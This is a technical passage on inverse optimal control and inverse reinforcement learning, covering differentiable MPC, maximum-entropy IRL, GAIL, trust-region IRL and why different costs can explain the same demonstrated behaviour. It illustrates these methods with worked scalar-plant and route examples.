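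The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average, compared with 8.240 seconds for two-level optimisation. The two-level method tested here searched without gradients, so the factor of 15 overstates the advantage over newer versions. The single-level method also leaves out limits on states and actions. The KKT conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a minimum, so the method could return a trajectory that is not one, although this did not happen in the simulations.

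### Two-level optimisation and its gradient

In two-level optimisation, an inner solver computes the best plan z(θ) for the current weights θ, and an outer loop changes θ to reduce the imitation loss, for example L(θ) = ‖z(θ) − recording‖². The outer loop could try different weights, as Mombaur and colleagues' method does, but this becomes slow when there are many weights. The gradient of L gives a direction for changing all the weights at once. Computing it requires the derivative of z(θ) with respect to θ, but z(θ) comes from an iterative solver and has no explicit formula.

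One option is to unroll the solver, which means storing all its iterations and differentiating through them in turn. Memory and computing time then grow with the number of iterations. The alternative uses the fact that the final plan satisfies the optimality conditions, F(z, θ) = 0, regardless of how the solver found it. If θ changes slightly, z must change so that F stays at zero:

(∂F/∂z)(dz/dθ) + ∂F/∂θ = 0

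This is a linear equation for dz/dθ, and the chain rule then gives dL/dθ. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) states that the main requirement is a nonsingular matrix ∂F/∂z, so that the solution changes smoothly with θ.

A planner that looks one step ahead shows the calculation. From x = 1, it chooses u to minimise u² + p(1.2 + u)², where p is the weight to be learned. The optimality condition is

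u + p(1.2 + u) = 0

With p = 1 the plan is u = −0.6. Differentiating the condition with respect to p gives

du/dp = −(1.2 + u)/(1 + p) = −0.3

The demonstrator's action was −0.7, so the loss is (u + 0.7)² = 0.01 and its gradient with respect to p is 2 × 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.06. The gradient calculation did not use the solver's intermediate guesses. The gradient is negative, so the outer loop should raise p. A step size of 5 raises p to 1.3 and moves the action to about −0.68. Further steps approach p = 1.4, where the planner reproduces −0.7 exactly.

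This formula assumes that F is zero, so it can give the wrong gradient if the solver stops early. An active limit can also make the gradient zero. For example, if the action may not exceed 0.5 in size, the planner returns −0.5 for every p above about 0.71, and a small change in p within that range does not affect the loss.

### Differentiable MPC

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to MPC with nonlinear plants and limits on the action. Its inner solver repeatedly approximates the problem by one with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Once the approximation stops changing, the linear equation for the gradient has the same form as an LQR problem, so one extra LQR solve gives the gradient. Actions at their limits receive a derivative of zero. The time for this gradient step does not depend on the number of solver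 iterations, whereas the time for unrolling grows in proportion to it.

Their first imitation experiment used an LQR demonstrator with three states, three actions and a five-step plan. The learner knew the cost and had to infer the plant from the demonstrator's planned trajectories. Starting from eight random guesses, it found the true plant in half the trials and stopped at a local minimum with a wrong plant in the other half. Local minima were possible because fitting the plant was a non-convex problem, even though each planning problem inside it was convex.

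Amos and colleagues then used a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. The learner saw initial states and the demonstrator's planned actions, and in separate trials it learned the cost, the physical parameters of the plant, or both. The cost was a weighted distance to a goal state. Learning the weights and the goal together was unstable, so they alternated between learning one and the other every ten passes through the data. In nearly every case the MPC learners had a much lower loss than a recurrent neural network trained on the same demonstrations, and in many cases they recovered the true cost and plant. The comparison favoured the MPC learners, because they already had the correct form of the equations and only had to find a few numbers.

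A further experiment removed part of that advantage by giving the demonstrator's pendulum damping and a wind force that the learner's model could not represent. Fitting the model to observed state changes gave slightly better next-state predictions, but fitting it to the demonstrator's actions gave better imitation. All these comparisons measured errors in planned action sequences, so they do not show how the learned controllers would behave in closed loop.

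East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control*, addressed closed-loop stability for linear plants. They set the cost after the last planned step to xᵀPx, where P solves the LQR equations for the current weights and plant, and derived a formula for differentiating P. If the model is accurate enough and the starting state lies in a suitable region, the resulting MPC is stable and respects its limits. Their loss has two terms:

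L = average of ‖planned actions − recorded actions‖² + β‖Ax(t) + Bu(t) − x(t+1)‖²

The second term penalises errors in predicting the next state, so it can expose a wrong plant model that the actions alone would not. For example, a model in which the deviation grows by 10% a step without control, with the cost 0.98x² + u², gives exactly the demonstrator's gain of 0.7. But from x = 1 it predicts a next state of 0.4, while the recorded next state is 0.5. One danger of learning cost and dynamics together is that this term cannot expose every wrong plant model. The model 0.92x + 0.6u from the previous section is wrong, yet it predicts all of this demonstrator's states correctly.

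East and colleagues' experiments left out the prediction term. In the first, the learner had to infer the dynamics of seven mass-spring-damper systems from planned actions. The imitation loss became small for all seven, but two of the learned models were wrong when the controller planned two steps ahead. The controllers using those two models still stabilised their systems but no longer guaranteed that the state would stay within its limits. In the second experiment, the learner knew the dynamics of a ten-vehicle platoon and had to infer the cost. The learned weights generally did not converge to the true ones, although every controller in the reported simulation kept the vehicles safely apart. East and colleagues point out that many weight matrices lead to the same actions in this problem, so a large error in the weights need not mean a wrong cost.

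### Pontryagin differentiable programming and later solvers

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*, differentiate Pontryagin's conditions for the original nonlinear problem. Let X(t) and U(t) be the derivatives of the planned state and action with respect to a cost weight. On the scalar plant they satisfy

X(t+1) = 1.2 X(t) + U(t), with X(0) = 0

because changing the cost cannot change the starting state. The derivatives thus follow a linear plant of their own. Jin, Wang and colleagues prove that they also satisfy the optimality conditions of an LQR problem on that plant, so a standard backward and forward pass computes them. Time and memory grow in proportion to the length of the plan.

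They report that this ran 1,000 times faster than differentiable MPC on a pendulum, and attribute the gap to the large matrix that differentiable MPC has to invert. But Amos and colleagues describe solving the same equations with an LQR recursion, which avoids the full inversion, so part of the gap may come from how the methods were implemented.

In imitation tests on a cart-pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor, the method learned cost and plant parameters together. It reached a much lower imitation loss than residual minimisation or behaviour cloning with a neural network. The comparison with residual minimisation is somewhat unequal, because that method is not designed to minimise the imitation loss. Two-level optimisation can also learn costs that are not weighted sums, and Jin, Wang and colleagues used it to train a neural network as the arm's cost function. The gradients are exact, but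 in general the search is guaranteed to find only a local minimum.

Later work has mostly made the inner problem faster to solve and more general. *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) obtains equivalent gradients from a different trajectory solver and includes limits on both states and actions. *TurboMPC* (2026) also handles both kinds of limits and runs entirely on a graphics processor. In simulations that included imitation learning for a humanoid robot, it was up to 15 times faster than the leading differentiable solvers for ordinary processors and up to 58 times faster than those for graphics processors. Faster solvers do not make the outer problem convex, and *A penalty-type method for relaxed inverse optimal control problems* (2026) still describes two-level problems as generally unstable. It proposes a method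 that needs only one inner solve per iteration.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Residual minimisation assumes that each recorded action was optimal given the actions that followed it, so one mistake can change the interpretation of the others. Suppose the demonstrator again applies −0.7 at x = 1, but then overcorrects at x = 0.5 with an action of −0.5 instead of −0.35. With r = 1 the equations become

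λ(1) = 1.4,  λ(2) = 1,  λ(1) = q + 1.2 λ(2)

and give q = 0.2. An LQR with this cost has a gain of about 0.56, although the demonstrator's two actions correspond to gains of 0.7 and 1. The large second action makes the avoidance of later effort account for most of the benefit of the first, which leaves little to attribute to the cost of deviation. A two-level method that plans afresh from each recorded state and compares only the first action would choose a gain of 0.76 and q ≈ 0.82.

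The main argument for two-level optimisation with imperfect demonstrators is that it directly minimises the distance between the reproduced trajectory and the demonstration, at least if its search avoids poor local minima. Jin, Wang and colleagues note that a small violation of the optimality conditions does not ensure that this distance is small. The advantage of two-level optimisation is smaller when the imperfection is an incomplete list of features. Johnson and colleagues added unknown terms to the demonstrator's true cost and found that residual minimisation recovered the cost better than the methods that plan repeatedly when these terms were small, and performed about as well when they were large.

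How much noise affects two-level optimisation depends on the loss. In the earlier example with a sensor error in x(1), a loss that compares the recording with a whole trajectory planned from the known starting state recovers q = 0.56 as recordings accumulate, because the errors average out. Planning afresh from each recorded state uses the noisy measurement as a starting state and gives a gain of about 0.67 instead of 0.7, nearly the same error as residual minimisation. Whole-trajectory losses therefore handle sensor noise better, but Cao and colleagues show that they bias the estimated cost when the demonstrator was reacting to disturbances.

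## Matching the statistics of whole trajectories

Comparing a learner's trajectory with a recording point by point works badly when no two runs are alike. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a car that retraced a recorded path would ignore the traffic around it. Abbeel and Ng instead compare totals over whole runs, such as how often the car collides or how long it stays in the middle lane. Recordings alone cannot supply the learner's totals, so someone has to run the learner on the plant or simulate it with a plant model.

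### Feature expectations

The feature expectation μ(π) of a policy π is the average total of each feature over a run:

μ(π) = average of [ φ(x(0), u(0)) + γ φ(x(1), u(1)) + γ² φ(x(2), u(2)) + … ]

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the cost is c(x, u) = wᵀφ(x, u), the weights do not change from step to step, so the expected total cost is J(π) = wᵀμ(π). Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectation and J_E for its expected cost. Then

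|J(π) − J_E| = |wᵀ(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

If the feature expectations match, the two costs are equal for every w, including the demonstrator's unknown weights. If the expectations differ by at most ε and ‖w‖ is at most 1, the costs differ by at most ε.

On the scalar plant with γ = 1, the demonstrator's rollout from x = 1 has a total x² of 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.333 and a total u² of 0.49 × 1.333 = 0.653. With q = 0.56 and r = 1, its cost is 1.4, which matches the value of P found earlier. Any learner with the same two totals has the same cost as the demonstrator, whatever q and r are.

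This guarantee covers only the features on the list. Suppose the list contains x² but not u². A gain of 1.7 multiplies the deviation by −0.5 at each step, so its total x² is 1.333, the same as the demonstrator's. But the state changes sign at every step, and the total u² is 3.853. Under the demonstrator's cost function, 0.56x² + u², this learner's total is 4.6, compared with 1.4 for the demonstrator.

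Two controllers can also have equal costs but behave differently. Suppose a driver keeps to the middle of the road and the only feature is lateral position. A learner that drives along the left edge in half its runs and along the right edge in the others has the same average position. On the scalar plant, however, matching both x² and u² determines the behaviour, because u = −0.7x is the only policy that achieves the minimum cost of 1.4. Abbeel and Ng also state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

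The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every earlier policy by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls below ε. It can then mix the policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run, to come within ε of μ_E.

The number of recordings needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states. For two features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound is about 1,750 recordings. That is enough for a 95% probability of coming within 1 of the demonstrator's total reward, which cannot exceed 10.

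Running the learner takes a lot of computation, but it can expose failures that an imitation loss misses. The earlier learner that applies no control has a tiny loss, but its x² sums to about 0.33 over a 20-step rollout from x = 0.01, compared with 0.00013 for the demonstrator.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many policies can have the same feature expectation, and many weights can make the same policy optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing a probability distribution over trajectories. Among all distributions with the demonstrator's feature averages, they take the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. On a deterministic plant it has the form

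P(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,  with c(τ) = wᵀf(τ)

Here f(τ) contains the feature totals of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7, so a demonstrator's mistakes are unlikely under the model but not impossible.

The method chooses w to make the recordings as probable as possible. The loss is the average of −log P(τ) over the recordings, and its gradient is

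gradient = f_E − f_L

where f_E is the demonstrator's feature average and f_L is the average that the model predicts with the current weights. If the learner has too much of a feature, gradient descent raises its price.

Suppose three routes lead to the same place and differ only in their kilometres of local road. The demonstrator averages 1.4 km. With w = 0, all routes are equally likely and the learner averages 2 km, so the gradient is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. A step of size 1 raises w to 0.6.

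| Route | Local road | Demonstrator | w = 0 | w = 0.6 | w = 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 km | 70% | 33% | 54% | 68% |
| B | 2 km | 20% | 33% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 3 km | 10% | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Average | | 1.4 km | 2 km | 1.62 km | 1.4 km |

At w = 1.06 the averages agree and the gradient is zero. The route probabilities still differ slightly, because the model matches only the average distance.

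The overall size of the weights now matters. On the scalar plant with q = 0.56 and r = 1, the model's action has mean −0.7x and variance 1/(2(r + P)), or about 0.21. Doubling both weights leaves the gain unchanged but halves the variance, so the size of the weights reflects how consistently the demonstrator acts. If every recorded action is exactly −0.7x, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so the weights never converge.

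Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types and turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. A model that assigned probabilities turn by turn reached 77.7%, a small difference that Ziebart and colleagues report is statistically significant.

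The road network was deterministic. For random plants, Ziebart and colleagues approximate a trajectory's probability by multiplying exp(−c) by the probability of its random outcomes, which can favour a risky action even when its expected cost is higher. For example, if one action costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always costs 2, the risky action has a weight of about 0.5 and the safe one exp(−2), or 0.14. The model therefore predicts the risky action 79% of the time, although its expected cost is 5. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, weights the actions by exp(−5) and exp(−2), so it predicts the risky one about 5% of the time. The adversarial and trust-region methods below build on this later version.

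### Guided cost learning

For a robot arm, Z is an integral over every possible motion, and an exact calculation is out of reach. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from M sampled trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q(τⱼ), the sampler's probability density at τⱼ, corrects for trajectories that the sampler produces too often or too rarely. The estimate is poor if the sampler rarely produces low-cost trajectories, because these contribute most to Z. But which trajectories have low cost depends on the cost function being learned.

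Guided cost learning therefore trains the sampler and the cost together. The robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm updates the cost using all the runs so far. The algorithm then improves the policy for the new cost while keeping some randomness. The cost can be a neural network, and the method needs no plant model in advance because it fits local linear models to the runs.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The robot placed a dish in a rack successfully every time, both with the policy from training and with a new policy optimised for the learned cost. When pouring almonds into a cup, it succeeded in 84.7% of attempts with the training policy but only 34% with a new policy optimised for the learned cost. They conclude that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest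 keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is reasonable if the robot only needs to perform the trained task, but it gives up the main reason for using IRL instead of imitation.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Abbeel and Ng's weights act as a kind of classifier. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that they separate the demonstrator from all earlier learners, and that the next policy is the one that looks most like the demonstrator under those weights. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the weights with a neural network.

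Their method, GAIL, rests on a theorem about the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If IRL can choose any cost function at all, the policy it leads to has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The cost serves only to enforce this match, so an engineer who wants just the behaviour can match occupancies directly. With limited recordings an exact match would rule out every state and action that the demonstrator happened not to visit, so GAIL uses a classifier to measure the difference more smoothly. It repeats three steps:

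1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier D(x, u) to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the demonstrator.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to reduce the total of log D(x, u) over its runs.

For a learner with occupancy ρ_L and a demonstrator with occupancy ρ_E, the best possible classifier is

D = ρ_L / (ρ_L + ρ_E)

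In the three-route example, a learner that chooses the routes equally often gets D = 0.32, 0.63 and 0.77 for A, B and C. The costs, log D, are −1.13, −0.47 and −0.26, so the learner shifts towards A, which has the lowest cost. If it overshoots and takes A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the costs become −0.58, −1.61 and −1.10, and A now has the highest cost. Once the learner matches the demonstrator's 70%, 20% and 10%, every route has D = 0.5 and a cost of −0.69. Training a new controller on this final cost would therefore not favour any route.

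The classifier measures how the current learner differs from the demonstrator, and this difference disappears when training succeeds. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as IRL, because GAIL does not recover a reward. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that a converged classifier cannot serve as the reward for training a policy from scratch. In practice, the classifier's output may never become the same for all inputs, but the remaining differences mostly reflect the last learner's errors.

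A different classifier can keep the cost. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) gives the classifier the learner's own trajectory probability q(τ), so training only has to fit exp(−c(τ))/Z to the demonstrator's probability. The classifier's output still approaches 0.5, but the cost inside it continues to vary between trajectories. For the three routes it would be 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, up to a constant. The paper proves that this procedure is equivalent to guided cost learning. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduces adversarial IRL, which uses a related classifier and can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and under restrictive conditions.

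GAIL copied behaviour well in Ho and Ermon's tests on nine simulated control tasks. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of that performance. Methods that matched a fixed list of features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Under Ho and Ermon's analysis, this would be because the list was too restrictive to express the demonstrator's cost function. Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one arm-reaching task.

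GAIL needed few demonstrations, but about as many rollouts as it had taken to train the demonstrator by reinforcement learning. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper, called this need for access to the controlled system the method's major limitation.

### Trust-region IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL in its original form searches for a new optimal policy after every change in the cost. GAIL avoids this by taking small policy steps, but each step follows a cost that is valid only near the current learner. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also take small steps, but after each one they adjust the reward so that the new policy is optimal for it. Each iteration has four steps:

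1. Run the current policy and train a classifier to estimate log(ρ_E/ρ_L) for each state and action.
2. Blend this estimate into the reward r: r_new = (1 − ε) r + ε β log(ρ_E/ρ_L).
3. Improve the policy for r_new, but only within a trust region, a limit on how far it may move from the old policy.
4. Recompute the reward from step 2 with the smaller step size ε/(1 + η).

The number η measures how strongly the limit in step 3 restricted the policy. If ε = 0.4 and η = 3, for example, the reward moves by a step of 0.1 instead. Diwan and colleagues prove that the policy from step 3 is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for the reward from step 4, though it is generally not optimal for r_new. Repeating the steps therefore brings the learner steadily closer to the demonstrator without a full policy search, at least when the estimates are exact.

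The update in step 2 comes from Arenz, Abdulsamad and Neumann, in *Optimal Control and Inverse Optimal Control by Distribution Matching* (2016). They used LQR solutions to match the mean and variance of a demonstrator's states over time, and found this update up to several orders of magnitude more efficient than following the gradient.

The reward does not vanish at the end of training because the constant β, which sets how much matching counts relative to randomness, magnifies a small remaining mismatch. With β = 100 in the three-route example, the learner settles at 69.7%, 20.2% and 10.1%, close to the demonstrator's 70%, 20% and 10%. The classifier's output is almost the same for every route, but multiplying its log-ratios by 100 gives rewards of about 0.44, −0.80 and −1.48. A new policy trained on these rewards with the same entropy term would reproduce the learner's choices. In practice,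 the reward blends the outputs of the last classifier and many earlier ones.

Diwan and colleagues compared the method with others on eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 training runs per task. On a scale where 1 is the demonstrator's performance, it scored 0.79 in aggregate, GAIL 0.33 and adversarial IRL 0.17. The 0.79 came from the best-performing version of the method, which departs slightly from the theory by enforcing the limit in every state. A version closer to the theory scored 0.63. The GAIL score is well below what Ho and Ermon reported on several similar robots, so part of the gap may come from the harder tasks or the training set-up.

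A more direct test of the reward is to freeze it and train a new policy from scratch:

| Task | Trust-region IRL, original policy | Trust-region IRL, new policy | Adversarial IRL, original policy | Adversarial IRL, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

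The reward from trust-region IRL remained usable in most of these tasks, although the new policy scored lower than the original in every task. On the hopper, adversarial IRL imitated the demonstrator better but learned a much worse reward. When the researchers shortened and disabled the ant's front legs, policies trained on the frozen rewards scored 0.89 for trust-region IRL and 0.42 for adversarial IRL. With the half-cheetah in Martian gravity, the scores were 0.30 and −0.10, respectively.

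In these reward tests, Diwan and colleagues used a version of trust-region IRL that builds its reward from chosen features. They report that such features can greatly improve the learned reward, so the results do not isolate the effect of the new update. The method is slower than GAIL. On the ant, it takes 82 seconds per million steps with its largest classifier buffer, while GAIL takes 51.

### Training an MPC cost with a classifier

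*GAN-MPC* (Burnwal, Santara and colleagues, 2023) uses a classifier to train V, the MPC's cost on the last planned state. The classifier only compares the resulting trajectories with the demonstrator's, so V remains even once the classifier gives every trajectory the same score. However, different choices of V may produce the same trajectories.

GAN-MPC is meant for a learner whose plant differs from the demonstrator's, so it matches states rather than actions. On the scalar plant where the deviation grows by 80% a step without control, for example, halving it each step takes a gain of 1.3 instead of 0.7. The method learns a model of the new plant, uses it to simulate rollouts from the demonstrator's starting states, and trains the classifier on these rollouts. It still uses the recorded actions to pre-train the plant model and to give the MPC solver a first guess.

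Burnwal and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks with 50 recordings each. In most settings it did as well as or better than MPCs trained to minimise the squared distance to the recorded trajectories, though its performance fell as the two plants became less alike. On the running task, learners with a broken front ankle landed in other ways, such as on the rear foot.

The learners needed only 5,000 to 10,000 steps on the actual plant, whereas Diwan and colleagues' experiments ran for tens of millions. The tasks differ, but much of the reduction probably comes from using a plant model for the rollouts. But the classifier then evaluates simulated behaviour, so an error in the model can make a poor cost function look like a good match.

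## Why different costs explain the same behaviour

All the methods described so far evaluate a cost function by the behaviour it produces. If two costs produce the same behaviour, more recordings made under the same conditions cannot distinguish them. Which one a method returns then depends on its starting guess, its normalisation or its list of features. The cost is not identifiable, or only partly identifiable. This matters to an engineer if the costs lead to different behaviour elsewhere, for example at a limit the controller never reached in the recordings or on a plant that has changed.

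### Changes to a cost that leave the best policy unchanged

A constant cost explains any recording, as all-zero weights do, because all behaviour then costs the same. Adding a constant to any other cost leaves the best policy unchanged if all runs have the same length. If the controller can end a run early, a cost per step gives it a reason to do so. Multiplying a cost by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. The recording may not determine even the shape of the cost. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) point out in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* that u² and u⁴ both make u = 0 the best action.

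Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, is less obvious. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(x(t+1)) − Φ(x(t)) to the cost or reward of each step. Over n steps the discounted additions sum to

[γΦ(x(1)) − Φ(x(0))] + γ[γΦ(x(2)) − Φ(x(1))] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(x(n)) − Φ(x(n−1))] = γⁿΦ(x(n)) − Φ(x(0))

because every intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(x(n)) vanishes as n grows. Only −Φ(x(0)) remains, and it depends on nothing but the starting state. The totals of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

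On the scalar plant we can set γ = 1, as long as the rollouts end at zero and Φ(0) = 0. The potential Φ(x) = x² adds (1.2x + u)² − x² to the demonstrator's cost, 0.56x² + u², which gives x² + 2.4xu + 2u². The table compares three costs that all give a gain of 0.7 on the original plant.

| Potential | Resulting cost | Gain on the original plant | Gain if the planner ignores all later steps | Gain when the uncontrolled deviation grows by 80% a step |
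|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56x² + u² | 0.7 | 0 | 1.35 |
| x² | x² + 2.4xu + 2u² | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.12 |
| 1.4x² | 2.4(u + 0.7x)² | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The potential 1.4x² is the demonstrator's optimal total cost from state x. Using it makes the present step's cost include all future consequences of the action, leaving only a penalty for departing from u = −0.7x. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that its simplest algorithm learns a reward of this kind, which scores each action by comparing it with the demonstrator's policy.

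For LQR problems in general, Zanon and Bemporad list three operations that keep the gain K:

- multiplying the whole cost by a positive number
- adding x₊ᵀP₂x₊ − xᵀP₂x, where x₊ is the next state, which is potential shaping with a quadratic potential
- adding (u + Kx)ᵀP₁(u + Kx), a further penalty on departures from the controller

P₁ and P₂ can be any symmetric matrices that keep the total weight on such departures positive definite, so every stabilising gain has infinitely many matching costs.

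### A limit the recordings never reached

The choice of matching cost can affect an MPC only when a limit is active. If the final cost uses the P that belongs to the matching cost, Zanon and Bemporad show that the total cost of a plan is

x₀ᵀPx₀ + Σ (uₖ + Kxₖ)ᵀ Γ (uₖ + Kxₖ),  with Γ = R + BᵀPB

The first term is the same for every plan, so Γ alone determines how the MPC departs from the old controller. With a single action, Γ is a positive number, and its size does not change the best plan. All matching costs for the scalar plant therefore give the same MPC, even at a limit. With several actions, the relative weights in Γ affect the best plan.

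Their example has one state and three actions:

x(t+1) = −0.8x(t) + 0.1(u₁ + u₂ + u₃),  with x at most 0.7

The old controller is u = −Kx with K = (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). From x = −1 it would apply (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) and take the state to 0.92, which breaks the limit. To stop at 0.7, the three actions must sum to −1 instead of 1.2, so together they must fall by 2.2. Zanon and Bemporad compare three matching costs in an MPC that plans one step ahead:

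| Cost | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the three departures | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Weight of 100 on the second departure, 1 on the others | −0.59 | 0.49 | −0.89 |
| Cost chosen for its numerical conditioning | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.42 |

Equal weights split the reduction evenly, so each action falls by 0.73. With a weight of 100 on the second departure, u₂ falls by only 0.01 and the other two fall by 1.09 each.

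Rollouts that start between about −0.76 and 0.7 never reach the limit under the old controller. On recordings of such rollouts, all three costs have an imitation loss of exactly zero. But if the demonstrator's cost has the weight of 100 and the learner's has equal weights, the squared action error at x = −1 is 0.78. Both controllers stay within the limit and reach the same next state, but they differ in how much they use each actuator. That would matter if, for example, the second actuator were a valve that wears out quickly. In a plant where the actuators affect different states, the trajectories would usually differ too.

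### A change in the dynamics

Consider a robot at a junction. Turning left takes it to a room with a charger and turning right takes it to an empty room. In either room it stops and the run ends. The true reward is 10 for stopping at the charger and zero for everything else. Now shape this reward with γ = 1 and a potential of 10 in the charging room and zero elsewhere:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
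|---|---|---|
| Junction, turn left | 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Junction, turn right | 0 | 0 |
| Charging room, stop | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Empty room, stop | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards give a total of 10 for turning left and nothing for turning right. Then a technician connects the steering the wrong way round, so the command "left" takes the robot to the empty room. The true reward is now higher for "right", but the shaped reward still gives 10 for "left", so a robot trained on it does not get charged.

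If someone recalculated the shaping from the room the robot actually enters, it would favour "right" again. The failure occurs because the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, which fixes the old destination inside it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason why shaped rewards may not survive a change in dynamics. The same thing happens in the table for the scalar plant, where the shaped costs contain the old growth factor of 1.2. When that factor becomes 1.8, the cost shaped by x² reduces the deviation to 68% at each step, compared with 45% for the original cost. The cost shaped by 1.4x² keeps the old gain, which no longer stabilises the plant. (An LQR solver, which considers only stabilising gains, would return 0.89 for this cost, and the deviation would shrink by only 9% a step.)

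Letting the reward depend on the next state as well does not solve the problem. In the recordings no left turn ends in the empty room, so the learned reward for that event could be anything. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a further ambiguity that arises when outcomes are random. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 4 and 0 for them have the same average as rewards of 100 and −96, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the first outcome later becomes certain, the action is worth 4 under one reward and 100 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the outcome probabilities have changed, for any values we choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour gives the actions those values under the new dynamics.

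### What the recordings can determine

A demonstrator that makes occasional mistakes reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. If a robot always turns left, an observer learns that left is better, but not by how much. If it instead turns left 90% of the time and follows the maximum-entropy model, the total value of left must exceed that of right by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

The 2.2 is a difference in total value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy gives no information about how to divide the two. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy π:

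f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here λ sets the amount of randomness and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. For a linear plant with one state variable and a quadratic reward, only the coefficients of a quadratic v remain free, much like the choice of potential in the table for the scalar plant.

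Observing a second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can help distinguish immediate from later reward. Suppose a robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 prefers to turn left. That preference could come from an immediate reward of 2.2 for turning left, or from reaching a charger worth 2.44 one step later, since 0.9 × 2.44 ≈ 2.2. A robot with γ = 0.25 would turn left 90% of the time in the first case and about 65% in the second. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behaviour under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, generally determines the reward up to a constant.

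They also tested this numerically on a random problem with ten states and five actions. The learner knew the dynamics and the demonstrator's exact policy, so there was no sampling error. From six random starting points, its loss fell close to zero and its action probabilities were off by only about 0.0001, yet the learned reward was clearly wrong. When the learner was also given the policy for a second discount factor, the learned reward came close to the true one, up to a constant.

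Researchers can also remove the ambiguity by allowing fewer kinds of reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a reward that depends only on the state, which works if the true reward does too and the dynamics connect the states well enough. In a maze whose wall had moved, only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. On a simulated ant with two disabled legs, it scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy learned with GAIL and 316 for training on the true reward.

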